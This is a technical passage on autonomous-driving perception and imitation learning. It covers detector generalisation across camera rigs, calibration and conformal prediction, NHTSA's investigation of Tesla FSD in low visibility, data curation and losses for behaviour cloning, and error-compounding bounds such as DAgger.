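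In a simulator, researchers can change the cameras and nothing else. For *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026), Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues at Porsche rendered identical scenes for 14 camera arrangements. They trained four detectors on one arrangement at a time and tested them on others. Three of the four lost nearly all their accuracy when the cameras' field of view changed beyond what they had trained on.

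A likely reason is that widening a camera's view from 65 to 90 degrees at the same resolution shrinks an object near the centre of the image to about 64% of its former width. A network that judges distance by apparent size would then estimate that a pedestrian 20 metres away was about 31 metres away. These detectors also receive data on the camera's position and lens, but evidently that wasn't enough to correct for the change.

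The detectors in this experiment were weak even on the camera arrangement they had trained on, with an average mAP between 0.09 and 0.16, so the size of the collapse may differ in a production system. Bader and colleagues also developed a measure of how different two camera arrangements are, using only the cameras' positions, directions and fields of view. For three of the four detectors, it ranked unseen pairs of arrangements by difficulty fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A manufacturer could use it to decide which vehicle models need new test data first.

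Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, also found that detectors performed significantly worse when moved to another vehicle's cameras. They reduced the losses by re-rendering the training data as the new cameras would have recorded it. Similarly, a detector optimised for one lidar setup often does much worse on data from another, according to *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025).

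Objects missing from the training labels are harder to study, because the test labels usually leave them out too. The same detector output scored far lower on Penquitt and colleagues' new KITTI labels than on the old ones, which had left out many of the objects the detector missed.

On this evidence, supervised detection is most reliable for common vehicles, in conditions the training data cover and with the cameras that recorded those data. YOLO11m's score for cars stayed within 6% of its clear-day level in fog, rain and snow. Accuracy falls for people in poor light, for rarer classes and after a change of sensors. A detector may also fail to report types of object that were never labelled in its training data.

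### Recognising an unfamiliar input

Since no test set covers everything, a driving system should also detect when its perception has become unreliable. The obvious signal is the detector's confidence. A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of detections with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

The expected calibration error measures the gap between a detector's confidence and its accuracy. Engineers sort detections into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of all detections. Suppose 60 detections have an average confidence of 0.9 and 80% of them are correct, while another 40 have an average confidence of 0.5 and 55% are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

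Calibration error leaves out missed pedestrians because they have no confidence score. In the weather study, YOLO11m's calibration error improved slightly at night, from 0.021 to 0.014, even though it missed many more people. Mahin and colleagues interpret low values like these as steady agreement between confidence and correctness, which is true of the boxes the detector reported. But a planner that relied on this number would have had no warning that the detector was missing more people at night.

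An out-of-distribution score is a number meant to be high for inputs unlike the training data. The simplest version is 1 minus the highest class probability. It can fail because the probabilities over the known classes have to add up to 1, so a mattress on the road may still get 0.9 for "car". Other versions measure how far the network's internal values for an input are from those for the training data.

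Engineers compare such scores by setting each score's threshold to flag a fixed share of unfamiliar test inputs, often 95%, and then measuring the share of familiar inputs it also flags, called the false-alarm rate. Some papers instead fix the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

A false-alarm rate that looks low in a paper can be too high for use in a car. Suppose 1,000 of a million frames are unfamiliar. At a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, the system correctly flags 950 frames and wrongly flags 49,950, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. At ten frames per second, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Reducing that to one an hour requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.003%. The detection rate also applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar input in the test, so a threshold chosen on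 fog images may not work for dust.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a detector's output into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability, called the coverage. It needs a calibration set of labelled examples that the network did not train on. For each example, engineers compute an error score, such as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct class. With n examples and a permitted error rate α, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. For a new object, the system keeps every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

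With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the system keeps every class with a probability of at least 0.3. If an object gets 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.35 for "cyclist" and little for anything else, the set contains both, and the planner can prepare for either. The method also works for positions. If the 90th smallest position error is 0.4 metres, the planner can allow a margin of 0.4 metres around each detected position.

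The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α, even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 90 is at least 90%.

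The coverage guarantee is an average over all objects. If 1% of objects belong to a class that the prediction sets never include, 91% coverage for the rest still gives about 90% overall. Engineers can calibrate each class separately, but they need enough examples of the rare ones. When the sets are built from detections, the guarantee also doesn't cover a person the detector missed.

Changing conditions break exchangeability. Suppose engineers calibrate by day, when 90% of position errors are under 0.4 metres. At night, perhaps only 70% are, so a system that still uses 0.4 metres has 70% coverage instead of the promised 90%. Coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the two conditions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any one event. This distance is small for similar conditions, but it is close to 1 when they have little in common, and the guarantee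 is then worthless.

Engineers can calibrate separately for night driving, or give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the current scene. Both methods need labelled data from similar conditions, which developers are least likely to have for events such as dust storms. Consecutive frames also make a poor calibration set, because 30 views of one pedestrian provide far less information than views of 30 different pedestrians.

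### Tesla's software in reduced visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began dropping radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone. It also introduced software, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, that is meant to recognise when conditions such as glare or fog have made the camera images too poor to rely on, and to warn the driver.

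NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17, 2024, based on reports of four crashes. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes as often the last step before a recall. By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles.

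NHTSA reports in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that, in the crashes it has reviewed so far, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In the document opening the new phase, NHTSA raises the concern that the warning system falls short both in its original form and after an update. These findings concern individual crashes, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether the vehicles have a safety defect.

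Tesla's account is known mostly from NHTSA's summaries. Tesla began developing the update on June 28, 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

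Tesla has been more confident in public. On an April 2025 earnings call, it said that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance from glare. In a letter to Tesla dated July 2, 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA quotes a company post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and an Elon Musk post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks whether such statements match what the system can do. It had already raised concerns that drivers may not realise they are responsible for choosing the conditions in which to use the system.

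In much of the letter, NHTSA asks for the kinds of measurement described above. It wants counts of correct warnings, false warnings and missed conditions for two versions of the warning software, along with the thresholds and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training data. It asks which changes Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking, and whether they caused more missed detections. It also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

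In the letter, the regulator also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. According to Electrek (2026), the title had not appeared in public before. The document's contents are still not public, and the title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla knew. Waymo says the radar on its cars works through heavy rain, fog and dust, but Waymo is a competitor, and its claim doesn't include a measurement of how many crashes radar prevents.

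Nine crashes don't give a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far its cars have driven on FSD in fog or glare. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by visibility. Its definition of reduced visibility largely leaves out ordinary rain and darkness, which a car can handle with its wipers and headlights. The investigation therefore won't settle how well FSD detects people at night.

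Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. On August 6, in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the 24 questions, including those on the individual crashes, photon-counting and "Radar Saves Us". The answer to the question about correct, false and missed warnings was still due on August 12. As of early December 2026, the analysis appears to still be open, with no recall and no published answers from Tesla.

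## Recording human driving and training a policy to copy it

Developers record people driving and train a policy to copy them so that it learns judgments that even perfect detection of other cars doesn't settle, such as how fast to drive in fog. Before training, they have to decide whose driving to record, which recordings to keep and exactly what the policy should reproduce.

### Choosing drivers and discarding bad driving

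A cloned policy learns its drivers' habits along with their skill. If they roll through stop signs on empty streets, the policy minimizes its loss by doing the same. Recordings from trained test drivers are more consistent, while those from customers' cars cover more places and more unusual events. Driving customs differ from place to place, so it matters where the data is recorded. *ReDrive* (2026) describes the nuPlan dataset as having about 1,200 hours of driving from four cities, and NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles dataset as having about 1,700 hours from more than 2,500 cities in 25 countries.

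Software can flag speeding, lane departures and hard braking in the recordings, but someone should review the hard braking before deleting it. A simple filter would remove bad examples, such as a driver braking late because of a phone, along with some of the best in the dataset, such as a driver braking hard for a child.

Adding recordings can also make a policy worse. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to drive in simulations reconstructed from real recordings. Removing one block of extra imitation samples raised the adapted policy's score by 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an uncertainty interval of 0.014 to 0.054.

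Even careful human drivers don't always drive as well as possible. The reinforcement-learning planner in *DriveZero* scored higher on nuPlan's tests than a replay of the human drivers' logs. The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, because a replay can't adjust when the simulated traffic departs from the recording.

### Balancing rare manoeuvres

Most driving consists of staying in a lane. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 8,000 hours of NVIDIA's recordings were 91.8% lane keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes. If every frame has equal weight in training, lane keeping counts almost 18 times as much as turning. Sampling turns five times as often raises their share to about 22%, but the policy then trains on the same turns repeatedly and may memorise them.

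Counting recordings can hide the imbalance. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) used the autopilot of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, as the expert. The autopilot picks a direction at random at each junction, so Kieto wrote a program to control the mix of manoeuvres. The program finds which manoeuvres are possible from a starting point, lets the autopilot drive for 30 seconds and identifies the manoeuvre it made from the car's heading. It keeps the recording only if that manoeuvre was one of the possible ones and its quota isn't full.

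The resulting set of recordings was balanced, but 89% of the training examples still showed straight driving. This was because each example covered a quarter of a second, and most of a 30-second recording of a turn shows the road before and after it. Kieto also dropped examples that mixed directions, which removed some of the moments when the car was starting to turn.

Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, suggest scoring each scenario s before spending effort on it:

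V(s) = w_r R(s) + w_u U(s) + w_d D(s)

Here R is how dangerous the situation is, U is the current policy's uncertainty about it, D is how much it differs from the existing training data, and the three w's set their relative importance. The scores need updating during training, because U falls for situations the policy has learned to handle. A recording from a faulty sensor can score high on U and D, so people still need to check what the formula selects.

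*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios to the training data worked better than sampling at random.

### Matching actions to what the sensors recorded

Each recorded action must be paired with sensor data from the same moment. At 50 km/h, an image a tenth of a second old shows the road from 1.4 metres further back. Kieto's program paired camera and lidar data only if their timestamps were at most 75 milliseconds apart, and discarded the rest.

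The images can also contain things the policy won't see when it is deployed. Kieto's simulator drew green dots along the route as a debugging aid during collection, and the camera recorded them. A policy trained on those images could learn to follow the dots instead of the road. Kieto disclosed the problem, which is easy to miss because it wouldn't show up in the loss.

### Commands, waypoints and tokens

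The most direct training target is the driver's own command. Kieto's policy outputs throttle, brake and steering 20 times a second. But the effect of a command depends on the vehicle. With the front wheels turned 5 degrees, a car with 2.7 metres between its axles follows a circle with a radius of about 31 metres, while a van with 3.7 metres between its axles follows one with a radius of about 42 metres.

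A policy can instead output waypoints, the positions the car should reach at set times. Naumann and colleagues used 15 waypoints covering the next three seconds, and in simulation a separate controller turned them into commands. Waypoints transfer more easily between vehicles, and engineers can check them against the positions of other road users before the car moves.

KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) points out that distance from the recorded path is a poor measure of danger. Suppose one plan stays in the lane but is 2 metres per second slower than the expert. Over 15 waypoints in three seconds, its average error is 3.2 metres. Another plan keeps the expert's speed but drifts sideways at 1 metre per second. Its average error is only 1.6 metres, but it ends up 3 metres to the side, possibly off the road.

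A third option is to divide the possible actions into a fixed list, such as steering ranges or short path shapes, and have the policy predict a probability for each entry. Researchers call the entries tokens, as in language models. Dividing actions into tokens loses some precision, and a policy that chooses steering and braking separately can combine two actions that don't fit together.

### Squared error and likelihood

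For commands or waypoints, the simplest loss is the squared error:

L = (1/N) Σ ‖yᵢ − π_θ(oᵢ)‖²

When training a policy to copy an expert's actions, developers often weight errors in some parts of the action more heavily than others. *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), which describes a miniature car, gives steering errors a weight of 1 and speed errors at most 0.25, because the car's speed is capped and staying on the route depends on steering. On a street with pedestrians, speed errors should have the greater weight.

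A likelihood loss applies when the policy outputs a probability distribution p_θ over actions:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p_θ(yᵢ | oᵢ)

The loss is low when the policy assigns a high probability to the expert's action. When actions are represented as tokens, this loss is the same cross-entropy used to train a detector to predict object classes.

Switching from squared error to likelihood helps only if the distribution can have more than one peak. If p_θ is a single bell curve of fixed width σ centred on the policy's output, −ln p_θ equals the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant, so both losses have their minimum at the same output.

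### Passing an obstacle on either side

Suppose a crate is lying in the road. Half the recorded drivers pass 2 metres to the left of it (−2) and half pass 2 metres to the right (+2). If the policy outputs a sideways position x, its average squared error is

½(x + 2)² + ½(x − 2)² = x² + 4

The loss is smallest at x = 0, where the car hits the crate. It is 4 there, compared with 8 for passing the crate correctly on either side. More recordings with the same split won't help. If 70% of drivers go right, the loss is smallest at 0.8 metres to the right, where the car probably still hits the crate.

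Absolute error doesn't solve the problem either. With an even split, every position from −2 to +2 has the same loss, so training doesn't steer the policy away from the crate.

One remedy is to include the chosen option in the policy's input. Naumann and colleagues include the type of the next manoeuvre, the distance to it and the angle of the turn, which they work out from the map and the route the driver took. This settles which way to go at a junction. But the crate wouldn't be in a navigation system's data, so the system's directions can't specify which side to pass it on. The route information also has to match the recording. At junctions, Kieto's program listed waypoints for the first available branch, which wasn't always the one the expert took.

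A policy can represent both choices with a mixture output, which predicts several bell curves and a probability for each. Suppose it predicts two equally likely curves, centred at −2 and +2 metres, each with a width of 0.3 metres. The average likelihood loss on these drivers is then 0.41, compared with 2.11 for the best single bell curve, which is centred at 0 with a width of 2 metres. The planner still has to pick one of the two curves, because averaging them would cause the collision again.

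A diffusion planner reaches a similar result by learning to remove noise from actions. In *Diffusion-2BC* (Machado and Antonelo, 2026), the training program mixes a recorded action y with random noise ε to get √ᾱ·y + √(1 − ᾱ)·ε, where ᾱ is close to 1 for slight noise and close to 0 for heavy noise. The network learns to predict the noise from this mixture and the camera image. To plan, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

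The loss on the noise is still a squared error, but here it does little harm. With ᾱ = 0.5, a noisy position 0.5 metres to the right is much more likely to have come from a driver who passed on the right, so the best guess of the original position is 1.8 metres to the right. Each further step makes the choice clearer, and the random starting value determines the side. Flow matching is a closely related method in which the network learns the direction from a random point towards a recorded action, then follows it in steps.

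In Claw, a test environment where several actions are right for the same input, Machado and Antonelo's method had 85% less error than squared-error cloning. Their plain diffusion policy was less consistent when driving through several CARLA junctions without a route. They got better results by adding a squared-error output during training and removing it afterwards. Diffusion also needs several passes through the network for each action.

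Planners that can represent several choices bring new risks. A car replans many times a second, and if each plan starts from new random noise, the policy can switch between passing a crate on the left and passing it on the right. The policy can also reproduce rare bad driving. If one recorded driver in 100 squeezed past the crate at high speed, a policy that has learned the distribution perfectly will do so in about one encounter in 100.

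*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (2026) argues that valid ways of driving differ mostly in speed rather than path. If half the drivers wait for a gap in oncoming traffic and half go at once, averaging their speeds produces a car that creeps into the other lane. The paper's method scores possible speeds instead of copying the recorded one. It raised the driving scores of two earlier end-to-end systems by 28.5 and 32.7 points out of 100.

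### What the recordings leave out

A log contains the driver's action but not the reason for it, as the residential street example showed. It also contains few emergencies. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset selected for rare, safety-critical events that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving, or about one second per hour. Logs also contain few recoveries from mistakes, as Pomerleau noticed with ALVINN.

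Demonstrations also don't show which actions were wrong. If a driver passed a cyclist too closely and nothing happened, the log looks like any other successful pass, and training pushes the policy to copy it. Deleting the recording removes the bad example but doesn't teach the policy that the pass was too close. For that, someone has to add a different kind of signal, such as a corrected path or a penalty.

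### When the expert knows more than the learner

In simulation, the expert is often a program that can read the exact position and speed of every object. Developers then train a student policy, which has only sensor data, to copy it. Suppose the expert brakes as it approaches a parked van because a pedestrian is behind it, still hidden from the car's cameras. In the student's training data, the car appears to brake for the van. Most vans have nobody behind them, so with a squared-error loss, the student learns to brake very slightly for all of them.

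Nguyen and colleagues studied this mismatch in CARLA and changed the expert to fit the student. The expert no longer reacts to road users or traffic lights outside the student's camera view. It brakes when a visible hazard is near, instead of relying on exact speeds to predict a collision. It also drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming cars at junctions.

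They also gave the student more information about the route. The expert followed a detailed route, but the student had received only one point to aim for. In the new version, the student receives the previous, current and next points, and its network combines them with the scene at an earlier stage.

The team tested each change on Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of about 2 km, and Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 metres. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction.

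| Training setup | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Expert limited to what the student can sense | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Route point combined with the scene earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three route points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |

Both experts score 73 on Longest6 v2, but a student trained on the new expert's driving does better, mainly on the longer routes. The last step added only 1.4 points on those routes, which is within the variation between training runs. With more data, a larger network and better sensors, the student reached 62.

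Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for human experts. It plausibly does, because a human driver can lean forward to see past a pillar, recognise a hesitant pedestrian's expression or remember that a school lets out at three. Developers can test for this by showing reviewers only the recorded sensor data and asking them whether the driver's action makes sense.

### Copying the current speed and other shortcuts

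In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described a problem they called causal confusion. If a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, a cloned policy that can see the light may learn to brake when it is on, because the light predicts the recorded braking very well. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the car doesn't stop. The researchers tested the idea by displaying the previous action on the screen in Atari games, and the policies that could see it played worse.

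*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) tested cloned policies in CARLA scenes with traffic. The policies achieved the best results at the time, but some stopped at a light and never started again. In the recordings, a car that is stopped in one frame is nearly always stopped in the next, so a policy easily learns to stay stopped. Researchers now call this failure the inertia problem or the copycat problem.

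Average error barely reflects the problem. In Kieto's training data, the expert brakes in only 2% of the examples, so a policy that never brakes gets the other 98% right. In a drone experiment in *Aero-VPA* (2026), the cloned policy had a median error of 0.02 metres per second on 5,000 held-out frames of expert flight, but it completed none of its 60 missions.

The drone's developers found the cause by replacing one input at a time with its value from a different frame and measuring how much the output changed. The policy was repeating its last command. When they trained another version without the last command as an input, it copied the measured velocity instead. Replacing the velocity changed the output by 1.17 metres per second, about as much as the expert's commands typically differed between two frames. The same test would work on a driving policy and needs no simulator.

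Car policies can do surprisingly well from this kind of information. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced a planner's live camera images with stored data from earlier drives at the same place, which describe the road but not the current traffic. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans, the planner scored 91.1 without cameras and 93.7 with them. In most of the cases the paper examined where the planner stopped at a crosswalk or red light without cameras, the car was already braking when the test began. Removing the cameras reduced performance much more on Bench2Drive and RealEngine, where a policy has to keep reacting as the scene changes.

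Removing past data doesn't fully solve the problem. Naumann and colleagues left out the car's past path so that their network would rely on the cameras, but they kept the car's speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Acceleration alone reveals that the driver has begun to brake.

Route points are another easy cue. When the next point was in an adjacent lane or inside an obstacle, an earlier version of Nguyen and colleagues' policy steered hard towards it and ignored hazards on the way. After the team weakened this tendency, infractions fell overall, but the car strayed from its route more often. Steering sharply back towards the points had made up for the policy's poor ability to recover from its own errors.

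*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* relies less on the recorded path. It trains the planner mainly against perception outputs, such as lane centrelines and the predicted movement of other cars, to avoid learning from noise in the expert's driving. Its policy completed 48.6% of Bench2Drive's routes successfully. Nguyen and colleagues' policy, which still copied an expert, later reached 86.8%, but it also used lidar and radar and learned from different data, so we can't tell from these results which approach is better.

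### KE:SAI's open recipe

The recipe that KE:SAI published in November 2026 combines several of these remedies in a network with 68 million weights. Its code, data and trained weights are public. Training takes less than a day on one machine with eight H100 processors. The training data contains roughly 1,800 hours of driving, with about 1,650 from the NVIDIA dataset, 124 from nuPlan recordings that include camera images, and 7 from training scenes in AlpaSim, a photorealistic simulator.

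The policy receives the current front-camera image, another from one second earlier and the car's speed. It can also receive three route points, 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. To prevent shortcuts, KE:SAI adds the speed and the route points only in the later stages of training:

1. In pretraining, the network learns perception from object boxes and an overhead map of the scene.
2. In midtraining, KE:SAI adds a planner that can see the car's speed. The planner learns to drive without route points, so at a fork it has to choose a branch from the scene alone.
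3. In posttraining, KE:SAI freezes the perception part of the network and gives the planner route points.

Even in the last stage, the training program drops each route point with a probability of 91%. All three points are missing in about 75% (0.91³) of the examples, so the policy still has to drive mostly from the images. The planner trains with flow matching, which lets it commit to one branch of a fork.

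With the same amount of computing, training first without route points and then with them worked better than supplying them from the start. Based on its ablations, which are experiments that change or remove one part of a system at a time, KE:SAI also credits flow matching, the earlier camera image and dropping the route points. The earlier image matters because a single frame doesn't show how fast other road users are moving. KE:SAI published a log of more than 50 experiments, including the failures, which should save other teams from repeating them.

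With the same weights across six benchmarks, the policy matched the best published policies trained only to copy human driving, without later closed-loop training or tuning for one benchmark. It also scored higher in AlpaSim than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, which has a much larger training set that NVIDIA probably selected from more than a million hours of driving. KE:SAI's training data included AlpaSim scenes, which may explain part of that lead.

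### Where cloning works and what more data adds

Cloning is most reliable in ordinary driving that closely resembles the recordings. After training on 3.3 hours of data, Kieto's small policy drove for hours in CARLA with no other traffic and had no collisions, on routes both inside and outside its training set. Kieto observed this in his own runs and gives no measured collision rate.

Policies trained by imitation perform worse in unfamiliar places, and worse on turns than on straight roads. On CARLA's Town13, a test with long routes and frequent hazards, Nguyen and colleagues' policy scored 14.7 with training data from the town and 4.0 without it. The rule-based expert scored 58.5. Charraut and colleagues also consider imitation good enough for regular driving but weak in new scenarios.

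Driving policies handle new objects poorly even on familiar roads. A talk by Andreas Geiger, listed among KE:SAI's *Talks*, describes Fail2Drive, a set of 100 paired CARLA routes with unfamiliar objects and situations. Leading policies did much worse on the unfamiliar versions. Some had memorised how to steer around particular obstacles and ignored new ones.

More data does help with common driving. Naumann and colleagues trained on sets ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours and tested in places that the training data didn't cover. They kept the mix of conditions the same, with about 5% of driving on snow or ice, so the smallest set had about 48 minutes of such driving and the largest about 410 hours. Once there was plenty of data, larger networks improved faster at lane keeping, lane changes and turns.

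Researchers often describe such gains with a power law, in which the loss is proportional to xᶜ, where x is the amount of data and c is a negative number. Every doubling of the data then cuts the loss by the same percentage. If c were −0.1, doubling the data would reduce the loss by about 7%, and halving the loss would take 1,024 times as much data. Further reductions therefore require more and more hours of driving, and a lower average loss could still come almost entirely from better lane keeping.

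The kind of data can matter more than the amount. In a talk on synthetic data, also listed by KE:SAI, Geiger reported that reinforcement learning in simulated versions of dangerous scenes cut collisions by 45% and had the same effect as 14 times more pretraining data.

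## Estimating how a copying policy's errors grow

A low error on recorded situations is weak evidence that a policy will drive well, as the cloned drone policy showed. Once the policy is in control, its errors can compound and lead to many more mistakes. Since 2010, theorists have tried to estimate how quickly these errors grow. Their answers range from no growth to exponential growth, depending on their assumptions.

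### The quadratic bound

The horizon T is the number of decisions in a drive. The error rate e is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert meets. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. An engineer can choose what to count, such as wrong decisions or steps spent outside the lane. J is the expected total cost of the drive. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that

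J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²e

Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in a situation the expert could also have reached, and e applies. The probability of at least one mistake in T steps is therefore at most Te. After the first mistake, e no longer applies, because it is measured only in situations the expert could have reached. Ross and Bagnell assume the worst, a cost of 1 at every step. There are at most T such steps, so the expected extra cost is at most Te × T.

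Take a ten-second drive with ten decisions a second, so T = 100, and let e = 0.001. If the error rate stayed at 0.001, the policy would make 0.1 mistakes per drive, or one every ten drives. The bound allows 10 mistakes per drive.

Some of that is slack, because the bound counts all 100 steps as lost even if the first mistake comes near the end. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, get a tighter sum by multiplying the probability that the first mistake comes at a given step by the number of steps left, then adding up the results for every step. Here the sum is 4.9.

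Growth on this scale can really happen. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. In training, the program receives the correct previous item. In use, it receives its own last output. The expected number of mistakes is

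T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1))/(4e) + 1/2

With the same T and e, the formula gives about 4.7. It fits a sequence made up of two symbols, in which one slip makes every later output wrong until another slip reverses it. The chance of a wrong output is 0.1% at the first step and 9% at the hundredth.

The bound becomes useless for longer drives. At 100 seconds, T is 1,000 and the bound allows 1,000 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. For a ten-minute drive, T is 6,000, and keeping the bound below one extra mistake requires an error rate below 1 in 36 million. By the 3/n rule used earlier for missed pedestrians, confirming such a rate takes about 108 million independent decisions without a mistake, or 3,000 hours of driving at ten decisions a second. In practice it takes far more, because consecutive decisions are not independent.

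T counts decisions, not seconds, so a policy that decides 20 times a second has a horizon of 200 for the same ten-second drive. With the same e, the bound rises from 10% of the steps to 20%.

### DAgger and the cost of one mistake

The weak point in the proof is that e covers only the expert's situations. Ross and Bagnell's early remedies included training a separate policy for every step, each on the situations that the earlier ones led to. This is hopeless when a drive has thousands of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell got a similar effect with a single policy. Their algorithm is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

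1. Start with an empty dataset and any policy.
2. In round i, let the expert and the current policy share the driving. At each step the expert's action is used with probability βᵢ, and the policy's action otherwise. Normally β₁ = 1, so the expert does all the driving in the first round.
3. Drive for T steps, as many times as the budget allows.
4. For every situation that came up, record the action the expert would take there, even if the policy was in control.
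5. Add these examples to the dataset and keep all the earlier ones.
6. Train a new policy on the whole dataset, then go back to line 2.
7. After N rounds, keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In the simplest version, βᵢ is 0 after the first round, which Ross and colleagues found often worked best. Line 4 is the main difference from behaviour cloning. If the policy drifts towards the kerb, the dataset gains an image of the approaching kerb paired with a steering command that leads away from it.

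With enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTe′ + a constant

The constant doesn't grow with T. The term e′ is the error rate of the single policy that best fits the situations from all the rounds. It may be higher than e because the dataset includes situations in which the car had already gone off course. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

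The factor uT comes from starting with a drive in which the expert makes every decision, then handing the decisions to the policy one at a time. Each handover adds cost only if the policy chooses a different action from the expert, and then it adds at most u. With an error rate of e′, T handovers therefore add at most uTe′.

If the cost is 1 for each step outside the lane and an expert needs at most half a second to bring the car back, then u is 5. With e′ = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost is at most 0.5 steps plus the constant, compared with 10 under the quadratic bound.

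Now suppose the cost is 1 for every step after a collision. Braking too late can add 1 for nearly every remaining step, so u can be close to 100. The extra cost is then 10 again. Labels from after the collision don't help, because no action can undo it. DAgger may still collect useful examples from the last moments before a collision, when braking would have worked, but the guarantee doesn't account for that.

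The guarantee also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to uT, which would be on the order of 500 in the lane example. Ross and colleagues further assume a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards everywhere and has a single lowest point. Training a deep network doesn't satisfy this assumption, so for modern driving policies the theorem is only a guide to what should help.

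### Whether querying the expert helps

Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem in which a policy with error rate e incurs an extra cost of about T²e. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would learn to solve that problem perfectly from one demonstration. The example shows how badly a policy with a given error rate can perform, but not whether cloning would ever produce such a policy.

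Rajaraman and colleagues therefore asked how well any learner can do with N drives in a world with S possible states. They proved that for every learner there is a problem on which it falls short of the expert by at least about ST²/N. This holds even if the learner can query the expert wherever it goes, because it has no data on what the expert would do, or where each action leads, in states that none of the N drives reached. Behaviour cloning already achieves the same rate when the expert always acts the same way in a given state, so DAgger can't improve on it in the worst case.

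This fits the DAgger guarantee, because in the worst case a mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, which makes u about T. The result is also hard to apply directly to a car with cameras, because no two images are exactly alike and S is therefore practically infinite. The scaling still carries over, so in such a worst case a drive twice as long needs four times as many demonstrations for the same total error.

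A learner with an accurate model of how actions change the state can do better. Rajaraman and colleagues describe a method for this case whose error grows with T to the power of 1.5. A manufacturer knows quite precisely how its car responds to steering but has no comparable model of other drivers.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, came to a more favourable conclusion about cloning. They studied policies trained with the log loss, which is the likelihood loss described in the previous section. If the expert always acts the same way in a given situation, the policy's extra cost after n demonstrations is at most

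8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

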